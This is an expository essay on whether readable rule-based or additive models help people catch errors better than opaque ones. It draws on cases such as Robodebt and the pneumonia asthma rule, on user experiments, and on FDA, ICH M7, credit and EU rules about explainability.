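People challenged Australia's Robodebt scheme early on. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator's overview of the inquiry, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that a tribunal rejected the use of averaging in many individual cases while the scheme was running. The inquiry also heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's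 legality. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, around the time of a Federal Court ruling that the scheme was unlawful.

The rule's simplicity probably helped critics, who could explain the error with a few lines of arithmetic. But Robodebt continued for nearly three years after the criticism became widespread, because officials who could have stopped the scheme did not.

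Michigan had used a similar calculation in MiDAS, a system it introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. Calo and Citron explain that MiDAS spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter, so someone who correctly reported no income for a week without work could be accused of fraud. They report that at least 90 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, although the state's own review reversed 70 percent. Faulty data also contributed to the errors. The state stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases only after people sued.

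### Whether readable rules shortened the delay

The table sorts the failures by cause. It separates the lead-test alert from the other hospital cases because the fault was in the rule.

| Cause | Cases | Could a reader see the fault? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation of a policy | Colorado's eligibility rules; Arkansas's handling of diabetes | Yes, by comparing the program with the law or the original algorithm | Widespread wrong decisions, audits and lawsuits |
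| Accidental edit | The lead-test alert | Yes, from the rule alone | A graph of alert activity |
| Change in surrounding data or software | The other three hospital failures | Only by looking beyond the rule | A demonstration and users' complaints |
| Rule that was unlawful as written | Robodebt | Yes, by comparing the rule with the law | Public criticism and tribunal cases |

In the hospital, readable rules did little to speed up the discovery of errors. Users' complaints and graphs of alert activity reveal errors equally well in a system that nobody can read. Reading the rules alone might have missed the lead-test failure, because the rule was correct by the time the researchers examined it. Readability was more useful for repairs. The team corrected the amiodarone rule within a day of investigating it, whereas fixing an opaque learned model might have required collecting new data and retraining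 it.

Readers had a much better chance of catching wrong translations, because they could compare the program with a correct text. But somebody needed access to both and a reason to compare them. Colorado's programmers had the tables but apparently didn't check them properly against the law. Applicants had a strong reason to check, but couldn't see which rule had affected them. In Arkansas, nearly ten months passed before the hand calculation in court, and De Liban told the judge that uncovering the error had taken "hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars". Most people who lose a few hours of care can't pay for that, and many wouldn't know there was an algorithm to challenge.

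Secrecy can prevent people from finding such errors. Idaho's health agency built its own tool to allocate home care and refused to explain the resulting cuts, claiming that the algorithm was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued and questioned agency staff under oath, but each said someone else was responsible for the tool. When experts were able to examine it, they found incomplete data and fundamental statistical flaws. More than 18 percent of the records contained missing or unbelievable information. The court ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. As in Arkansas, access came through a lawsuit, after the cuts had taken effect.

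In Houston, teachers challenged a private company's secret algorithm that the school district used to rate them and decide whom to dismiss. They couldn't reproduce their scores, so they couldn't identify a specific mistake as Fries did for Jacobs. They argued instead that it was unfair to lose a job because of a number that nobody outside the company could check. Calo and Citron report that the court agreed this violated their right to due process. The court also said that the proper remedy was to end the policy and leave the trade secrets intact, so the teachers could win without learning whether their scores were right.

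## Do people notice mistakes in a model they can read?

People who can read a model sometimes notice mistakes that accuracy tests would miss. The best-known example is a rule about asthma from a 1990s study of pneumonia. But experiments give little reason to expect people to notice such mistakes reliably, and in several experiments, people who could see how a model worked were worse at rejecting its bad predictions.

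### A rule about asthma

Doctors who diagnose pneumonia have to decide whether to admit the patient to hospital. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models for identifying patients at such low risk that they could safely stay at home. The Pittsburgh researchers used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11 percent of whom had died. They built the models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the rest.

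One of the eight was a neural network with about 600 weights. Another was a program that searched the records for if-then rules, such as one predicting death when systolic blood pressure is below 60. Its rule sets averaged about 200 rules. Unlike MYCIN's rules, which came from experts, these came from data, but people could still read them.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This surprised the researchers, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern arose because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

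Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 percent of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5 percent die in intensive care. Hospital records would show only the 5 percent death rate. A program that used those records to decide whom to admit would treat asthma as a reason to send patients home, depriving them of the care that kept earlier patients alive.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed this problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so the asthma rule would have predicted their outcomes well. Correcting it might even have lowered the model's score. A reader found this dangerous fault before the model was used, which makes the case good evidence for inspectable structure.

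The researchers already knew that their records covered only hospital patients, a general limitation that Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned about in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The models therefore relied on the assumption that people who did well in hospital would also do well at home. The asthma rule identified a group for whom this was false. Neither of these 1990s papers reports the rule, so the main source for the story is an account that Caruana, who had worked on the project, published with colleagues about two decades later.

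### Why the researchers rejected the neural network

The neural network was a strong candidate for the planned clinical trial because it was the most accurate model. But the researchers reasoned that if the rule program had learned the asthma pattern, the network almost certainly had too.

They could have dealt with asthma, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about similar patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive care, and the network might then recommend sending them home. Nobody could check for this by reading 600 weights. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, a simpler model that adds up a weighted score for each finding. It also treated asthma as protective, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

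The accuracy they gave up is harder to estimate. Caruana and colleagues report a wide gap on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

Those figures match a second dataset of 2,287 patients, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. The models in that paper predicted death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. The table shows how some of these models scored on the same number of test patients after training on 1,200 or 1,601 others.

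| Model | AUC after 1,200 patients | AUC after 1,601 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Rules found in the data | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Simple Bayesian model | 0.854 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression became worse with more data, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables. Its score of 0.77 is therefore a poor measure of how much performance is lost by using a readable model. The rules scored 0.851, which was not statistically significantly different from the best neural network's score.

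Caruana and colleagues reported that the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the larger dataset. The 1997 study measured the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive, and the rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. For predicting pneumonia deaths, at least, readable models seem to have performed nearly as well as the others.

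### Redrawing one term

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the larger dataset with a generalised additive model. This gives each finding its own contribution to the risk and adds the contributions together:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The model converts the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the odds, to a probability. Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can see on a graph. The curve can bend, unlike the straight line in logistic regression, so risk can, for example, stay flat until age 50 and then climb. The researchers also added ten terms for pairs of findings, such as age and cancer, and displayed them as coloured maps. The whole model had 56 terms.

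A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of 30 percent. The asthma graph showed a reduction in risk, and the table uses an assumed value of 0.3 for that reduction.

| What the editor does with the asthma term | Total | Predicted risk of death |
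|---|---|---|
| Leaves it at −0.3 | −1.15 | 24% |
| Deletes it | −0.85 | 30% |
| Redraws it as +0.3 | −0.55 | 37% |

The edit takes seconds and leaves the other 55 terms unchanged. But the correct value can't be estimated from the records, because they contain no asthmatic patients who stayed at home. Whoever edits the term has to rely on clinical judgement, much as MYCIN's experts did when they chose certainty factors. Retraining the model without asthma would be less predictable, because the terms for related findings such as wheezing might then include part of asthma's effect.

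The additive model achieved an AUC of 0.858, higher than logistic regression (0.843) and two opaque methods that combine many decision trees (0.846 and 0.849). The comparison did not include a neural network.

### What the readers had missed

The new graphs showed two more suspicious terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly because these patients also received earlier and more intensive care. The researchers in the 1990s had not recognised either pattern, even though they had readable models and had just found the asthma problem. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana also listed a history of heart disease.

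The asthma case shows that a reader can catch a dangerous fault, but it gives no detection rate, because nobody had planted faults in the model and counted how many the experts found. Reading one model also can't reveal everything in another. In a 2017 talk, Caruana asked what other bad patterns a neural network might contain that the rule program had missed.

The experts noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. Errors that look plausible are much harder to catch. In the additive model, the risk of death jumps slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain this by changing people's activity or health insurance, but acknowledge that it could also be chance. A doctor who thinks of a convincing reason for a curve may stop looking for a mistake.

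Another term assigns a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for BUN, a common blood test. This makes sense because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who seem healthy. But like the asthma term, it depends on how doctors behaved in the past. If a hospital changed its testing policy, the prediction could become wrong without anything in the graph looking strange.

The researchers also found a problem in the data by reading the model. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when they investigated, they found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. The database used zero for both normal and missing values, and 91 percent of patients had a zero.

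Whether a term is a mistake can also depend on the model's purpose. Caruana pointed out in 2022 that the unedited pneumonia model would suit an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing care. It needs repair only when doctors use it to decide how to treat patients, so a reader who doesn't know the intended use can't tell whether the asthma term is wrong.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

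The pneumonia researchers were looking for faults before anyone used the model. A doctor using a finished model has to recognise instead when its answer for one patient is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar task in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. They all saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other used eight facts about each apartment.

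The two-fact formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It ignored the number of bedrooms, so it predicted a price $700,000 higher for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms than for the same apartment with one bathroom. A participant who could see the formula had all the information needed to recognise that this was too much.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. But for the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The table compares the experiments using effect sizes in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. These are approximate conversions from the paper's test statistics.

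| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the inflated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections, by about 0.2 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole country | Smaller corrections, by about 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people received a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, by about 0.35; no significant difference with it |

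These effects are fairly small, but they are the opposite of what promoters of readable models would expect. The results for a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, were mixed. In the first two experiments, seeing a formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's prediction, but people who saw one made estimates that were further from the actual price.

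Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula's details distracted people from the odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because the harm largely disappeared when people saw a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People may also have anchored on the high price they had just worked out from the formula. The third experiment would have weakened that effect, because the number in front of them was their own earlier estimate.

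Seeing a model's formula may also make people less able to check the model independently. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-fact formula began making initial estimates close to the model's prediction before they saw that prediction. They had probably absorbed the formula's prices per bathroom and per square foot.

Seeing the formula didn't help people rely on the model when it was right, either. For ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-fact formula departed from the predictions about as much as people with the hidden eight-fact one. Both groups would have done better on average by copying the model. The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the prediction, as a fraction of the gap between the two. This fraction did not differ significantly between these groups.

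The participants were members of the public paid a flat $1 to $2.50, so the results may not carry over to doctors deciding about patients. The researchers also never asked participants to look for faults in the formula, but had done so themselves. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they noted that this would have been harder with a hidden model. Reading the formula in advance helped the researchers find a fault, while reading it when pricing an apartment had the opposite result for participants.

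### Data scientists and their tools

Professional experience may not solve the problem. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists used two tools for examining models. One displayed additive models like the pneumonia model. The other, SHAP, explains a prediction from any model, including an opaque one, by dividing it into contributions from the model's inputs.

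The researchers first interviewed six people about common problems in building and evaluating models. They then observed 11 data scientists using the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more. They concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the graphs meant. Caruana, who had promoted additive models for medicine, co-wrote the paper.

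This evidence is more descriptive than the apartment experiments, and it doesn't show how many more faults data scientists would have found without the tools or with better ones. But it weakens the assumption that a graph is readable just because its designer understands it. To read the pneumonia model's heart-rate graph, a doctor would have to know that zero could mean either "normal" or "not measured".

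### Accepting advice and questioning it

Studies of older systems often measured whether explanations made people more willing to accept a program's advice. In 1995, Richard Ye and Paul Johnson asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system that could trace its reasoning, justify its rules, or describe its overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

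This fits both the complaint that MYCIN's rule traces lacked medical reasons and what physicians had said they wanted. But Ye and Johnson chose auditing partly because people can't readily verify its judgements, so the increase in acceptance doesn't show that the auditors became better at spotting errors. A good justification might make them more likely to believe a bad conclusion.

Elsaesser (1987), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference*, reported that untrained users found a program's explanations of Bayesian calculations acceptable and understood its reasoning better with them. Understanding is closer than acceptance to what an auditor needs, but the apartment experiments show that people can understand a model well and still follow it when it is wrong.

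The most encouraging evidence from this period comes from *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993), which tested a program that explained a Bayesian network's conclusions about anaesthesia problems. People who received the explanations diagnosed problems more accurately than people who used the same network without them. They were also more confident, and more critical of the network.

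Greater confidence alone would be worrying, since it could lead people to accept wrong answers. Greater accuracy and more criticism together suggest that the explanations did more than persuade. But people can criticise a network without finding its actual faults, and their diagnoses might improve because they understand correct advice more easily. To test whether explanations help people notice mistakes, researchers need to include advice they know is wrong.

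In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a trial that tested whether clinicians notice mistakes in an opaque model. In the trial, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Without help, they were right 73 percent of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy was 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant.

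The explanations highlighted areas of a chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction, but the clinicians could not inspect the model itself. They might have done better with a readable model, because a term such as "age over 80 means pneumonia" is easier to dispute than a coloured patch on an X-ray. Still, the trial gives reason to doubt that medical training is enough for people to recognise a bad explanation.

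### When reading is most likely to help

Whether people notice mistakes depends a good deal on the model's size. A doctor could look through all 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had 4,456 terms. They examined its predictions for three patients and showed only the six most important terms for each. This can explain a prediction, but a dangerous term might affect only a few patients and never appear near the top of anyone's list. Even eight terms can be too many for someone who is busy with another task. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula made the least accurate estimates of any group that had a model's help.

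Readers also need to know the subject. The asthma rule looked wrong only to people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they needed to know how hospitals treated asthmatic patients to understand why the rule had arisen. A statistician without that knowledge might have accepted the rule because the data supported it.

Time helps most when the reader doesn't also have to make a decision about a patient. The pneumonia researchers could stop to investigate a strange rule, but a doctor in an emergency department has to think mainly about the patient. A hospital that wants to benefit from readable models should therefore have specialists review the terms before use, rather than rely on each doctor to check them during a consultation.

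Even careful readers find more mistakes when they have a reason to be suspicious. In the nuclear industry's experiment with planted faults, reviewers who received the results of automated checks found almost twice as many faults as those who didn't. The warning about unusual apartments similarly helped people notice a model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's, and keeping the formula hidden until they ask to see it.

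## Which regulators favoured readable reasoning?

Regulators of medical software, drug impurities and consumer credit have all favoured readable reasoning, but they have seldom required a readable model. More often they have offered an incentive to give reasons, such as an exemption from review or permission to skip a laboratory test. They have also approved unreadable models whose test results were good enough.

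### Medical software and "competent human intervention"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which by law can include software. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1987 draft policy under which companies did not have to notify the FDA before selling a computer product that gave people an opportunity for competent intervention. A second draft in 1989 kept this idea and served as the agency's working policy for almost 20 years.

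FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) quotes the 1989 wording of the exemption, which covered software intended to involve competent human intervention "before any impact on human health occurs", for example where a clinician could use judgement and experience to check the output. MYCIN would probably have qualified, because it advised a physician who then decided what to prescribe. But the exemption depended on the clinician's ability to catch errors and did not mention rules or explanations. An opaque program could also qualify if a doctor could tell from experience that its answer was wrong.

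By 1996 the FDA was having trouble applying this test, because software had become so complex that it was increasingly hard to decide when clinicians understood a program well enough to recognise a significant error. At a workshop that January, FDA official Harvey Rudolph listed six criteria for judging the risk of medical software (FDA, 1996). They included the "clarity of the algorithm", the seriousness of the disease and how quickly someone had to act on the information.

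Developers and medical organisations wanted to keep the exemption broad. *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997) presented the position of a consortium that included the American Medical Informatics Association. The consortium wanted hospitals to oversee most clinical software locally and the FDA to concentrate on high-risk systems that left little opportunity for human intervention. Randolph Miller had helped develop QMR, the diagnostic program behind QMR-DT, so the proposal came partly from people whose own work it would exempt.

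The FDA came closest to asking for a rule trace in 1998, in an appendix to its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software*. The agency advised companies to verify an expert system's knowledge base and look for contradictions among its rules. It also wanted the system to show the reasoning path behind each conclusion, so that users could judge whether the path was sound and whether the system had overlooked other paths.

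Neural networks could not meet that request, and the FDA called them "difficult (if not impossible)" to qualify by traditional methods. Rather than reject them, it asked designers, in non-binding guidance, to justify their training data, explain how they had stopped the network from learning irrelevant details, and test it on further data. Printing a reasoning path did not guarantee that anyone would notice when it was wrong, since unaided reviewers in the nuclear regulator's experiment had missed most of the planted faults.

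### The Cures Act exemption

Congress wrote a version of the exemption into law in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Clinical decision support is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
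3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition gives developers a strong incentive to make their software's reasoning readable, because exempt software can be sold without FDA review. In *Genetic database software as medical devices*, Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018) described a strict early interpretation, in which the FDA proposed asking whether users could reach the same recommendation on their own. They also warned that inscrutable algorithms were eroding the older exemption for human intervention.

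The current interpretation is looser. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and tell the professional about missing or unexpected patient data. The description can refer to an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning. A developer can therefore meet the fourth condition with an opaque learned model if the accompanying information gives a professional enough to review.

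In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program recommends follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. The program remains a device, and so doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the developer has not adequately disclosed which facts from the patient's record it uses, has not described the development and validation data in detail, and has not shown which variables most influenced the recommendation. The developer could probably fix all three problems without making the model itself readable. It could also leave the program as it is and apply for FDA authorisation, so losing the exemption does not bar an opaque model from the market.

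Another example, which closely resembles MYCIN, is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for devices. But a program for suspected bacterial meningitis would probably not qualify, however clear its rules, because the FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it can't qualify for the exemption either, however readable its reasoning.

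The concession for single recommendations dates from 6 January 2026, when the FDA revised its 2022 guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not seek public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. According to the National Law Review, the FDA also removed most of the wording that made urgent uses fail the third condition automatically, and now considers urgency under the fourth. The FDA reissued the guidance with a minor correction on 29 January and still listed that version as final in September 2026.

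It is hard to tell whether the exemption has made care safer. Device makers have to report certain malfunctions to the FDA, but makers of exempt software don't, so the exemption also removes a source of evidence. The FDA's examples of exempt software include reminders for preventive care. Being able to review the basis for each reminder would not have helped doctors notice that the Boston hospital's lead-test alerts were missing.

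### Two predictions for each drug impurity

Drug regulators went further and required written rules, though only alongside a statistical model. Medicines contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacturing, some of which may be mutagenic, meaning they damage DNA. The usual laboratory check is the Ames test, which exposes specially bred bacteria to a chemical and counts how many mutate. But *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* explains that it is often difficult or impossible to obtain enough of an impurity to test.

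In 2014, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, issued a guideline called M7. It lets companies predict the result of an Ames test from the impurity's chemical structure, and was the first international guideline to accept such predictions in place of biological tests when assessing risks to human health. It asks for two kinds of prediction:

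- **An expert rule-based system** looks for structural alerts, which are parts of a molecule that chemists associate with mutations. A typical alert is an amine group attached to an aromatic ring, because enzymes can turn such compounds into substances that bind to DNA.
- **A statistical model** learns from a large collection of past Ames results which structures tend to go with mutations. Nobody has to know the reason.

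Rule-based and statistical methods complement each other because they tend to fail differently. A rule-based system can miss a mutagen if nobody has written a rule for that type of chemical. A statistical model might identify it from similar compounds in its training data, but its predictions can also reflect coincidences in that data, and they are unreliable for chemicals unlike any in it.

| Rule-based system | Statistical model | What the company does |
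|---|---|---|
| No alert | No alert | Treats the impurity as non-mutagenic, without further tests |
| Alert | Alert | Applies the strict limit for mutagens or runs an Ames test |
| One gives an alert and the other doesn't | | Asks an expert to review the predictions |
| Either can't make a prediction | | Asks an expert to review the predictions |

The strict limit is usually 1.5 micrograms a day for a drug that people take for more than ten years. *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* explains that this corresponds to a theoretical increase in cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. Companies have good reason to want two clear results, which spare them both the limit and the test.

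The second prediction adds more protection when the two methods make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 30 of 100 mutagens. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about 9 mutagens will be missed by both, but if they fail on the same kinds of chemicals, both could miss the same 30. In practice their mistakes are likely to overlap somewhat, because the people who write the rules also learn from published Ames results.

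Disagreements are common. In 2015, Greene and colleagues tested several commercial systems on 801 chemicals. The systems had similar overall accuracy, between 68 and 73 percent, but they detected anywhere from 48 to 68 percent of the mutagens, so the most and least sensitive systems must have disagreed on at least a fifth of them. The 801 chemicals included many drug intermediates, which were probably harder to classify than the published compounds that developers use to build such systems.

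An expert can sometimes settle a disagreement by examining the alert. For example, an impurity might contain the same aromatic amine, in the same chemical setting, as the drug it came from. If the drug has already tested negative in an Ames test, M7 allows the company to treat the impurity as non-mutagenic. The expert can make this argument because the alert identifies a particular part of the molecule. A score of 0.7 alone from a statistical model would give the expert much less information, although many of these models also highlight the fragments or similar compounds behind a prediction.

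*Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* reports two surveys of American and European drug companies, most of which relied mainly on a rule-based system. At every company, at least 78 percent of the chemicals that the systems predicted to be non-mutagenic were in fact non-mutagenic. Expert review often raised the figure above 90 percent. This is decent evidence that review improves outcomes, because the companies could compare the predictions with real test results. But the figure also depends on how many of the chemicals were mutagenic. The surveys also predate the M7 guideline, so they do not measure its effect.

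*The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* similarly argues that review can make predictions roughly as accurate as the Ames test is reproducible. That is a sensible benchmark, since laboratories sometimes get different results for the same chemical. But the quality of a review depends heavily on the reviewer. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* notes that M7 sets out no specific strategy for expert judgement. *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop* describes a 2016 meeting in Tokyo that toxicologists organised because there was too little scientific consensus on how to apply it. Amberg and colleagues (2019), in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, later used companies' confidential data to estimate how often different combinations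 of results would lead to a mutagen being passed as safe.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score.

This is easy to do with a scorecard, which gives points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. The table shows an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 150. The last two columns give the average points for applicants who only just passed and for all applicants.

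| Factor | Applicant | Points | Maximum | Average, just passed | Average, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | One in the past year | 40 | 75 | 48 | 65 |
| Card balances | 80% of the credit limit | 25 | 65 | 42 | 45 |
| Oldest account | Two years old | 20 | 50 | 32 | 34 |
| Recent applications | Three in six months | 25 | 40 | 30 | 31 |
| Total | | 110 | 230 | 152 | 175 |

The applicant is 40 points short of the pass mark. Lenders often scale a scorecard so that a fixed number of points, such as 20, doubles the odds of repayment. On that scale, this applicant's odds are a quarter of the odds at the pass mark.

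Even with a scorecard that anyone can read, there can be more than one correct set of principal reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B gives two acceptable ways of choosing them. One compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and the biggest gaps are then card balances (17 points) and the age of the oldest account (12 points). The other compares the applicant with everyone who applied, and the biggest gaps are then late payments (25 points) and card balances (20 points). A lender that lists two reasons could therefore truthfully include late payments or leave them out, depending on the method.

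The applicant cannot learn from either list what would have changed the decision. Lower card balances could have earned up to 40 more points, just enough to pass. Without the late payment, the total would have reached at most 145. The commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

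An opaque learned model has no column of points to compare. Lenders that use one usually estimate each factor's contribution with a separate method, such as SHAP, which data scientists often misread. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, said a lender can't use its model's complexity to excuse a missing or vague reason. The Bureau warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest reason on a sample form isn't enough if it doesn't reflect the real one. The circulars interpret Regulation B, which neither exempts nor bans complex models.

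The rule therefore gives lenders a reason to prefer scorecards, whose explanations are easy to produce and defend. A notice can help applicants spot an error in their records, such as a late payment that never happened. It is much less useful for checking the model, because applicants see only a few factors from their own case and can't tell whether the lender gave card balances too much weight or whether a different model would have predicted repayment better.

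Regulation B also favours systems that have been tested. A lender may use age in a scoring system only if the system is statistically sound and based on data about past applicants, and even then it can't count old age against an applicant. A set of rules based on loan officers' experience would not qualify, even if it were clearly written.

### Written rules and credit scores in the European Union

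The EU's AI Act of 2024 counts only some readable systems as artificial intelligence. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate an output. The recital explaining this definition includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which infer from encoded knowledge, but excludes systems that use rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically.

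The boundary between AI and ordinary software is not obvious, because people wrote the rules in MYCIN too. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission classified early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. They encoded experts' knowledge, but an inference engine combined it to reach conclusions about a particular patient. A program that only carries out a fixed calculation is more likely to fall outside the definition.

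Robodebt's flawed averaging of income was a fixed calculation that people had specified, so a similar European scheme might fall outside the AI Act entirely, even though the Act classes AI systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. A small expert system used for the same purpose would probably be covered. The Act defines AI systems by how they work, and being readable does not in itself exempt them.

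European data protection law applies to both kinds of system if they process personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy.

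The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that one option was to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

A lender could not satisfy this ruling just by publishing the scorecard above. It could tell the applicant that lower card balances would have been enough to pass, which is more useful than a list of principal reasons. But the lender could produce the same kind of statement for a neural network by changing the inputs and rerunning it, without anyone understanding the network's weights. The ruling gives people a right to an explanation they can use, and inspectable structure is only one way to provide one.

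The Court also ruled that trade secrets do not automatically block such requests. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must submit the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on each side. This rule would have helped people like the Houston teachers, who never learned how their scores were calculated. It is still uncertain whether it will lead to fewer wrong credit decisions. The customer in Austria needed a court case to get an explanation of a decision the company had already made.

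### Approving models on test results

The FDA approved opaque models while it still recommended reasoning paths for expert systems. In 1995 it approved two computerised readers of Pap smears, the samples used to screen for cervical cancer. One of them, PAPNET, used neural networks to pick out suspicious cells. The FDA based the approvals on each device's design and the manufacturers' laboratory and clinical tests. It allowed laboratories to use the devices only to recheck slides that a person had already examined and judged normal.

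For programs that interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), familiar reasoning did not replace testing. According to Mark Massi of the FDA, the agency was less concerned about performance if the algorithm used traditional measurements and a suitable physician checked the output. But many users were not specialists, so the FDA routinely asked for performance statistics for every interpretation a program could give.

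Deep learning made such approvals common. By mid-2025, the FDA had listed more than 1,200 authorised devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. Most were authorised because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually with some performance testing. The list doesn't separate readable models from opaque ones, but many of the imaging products use deep neural networks.

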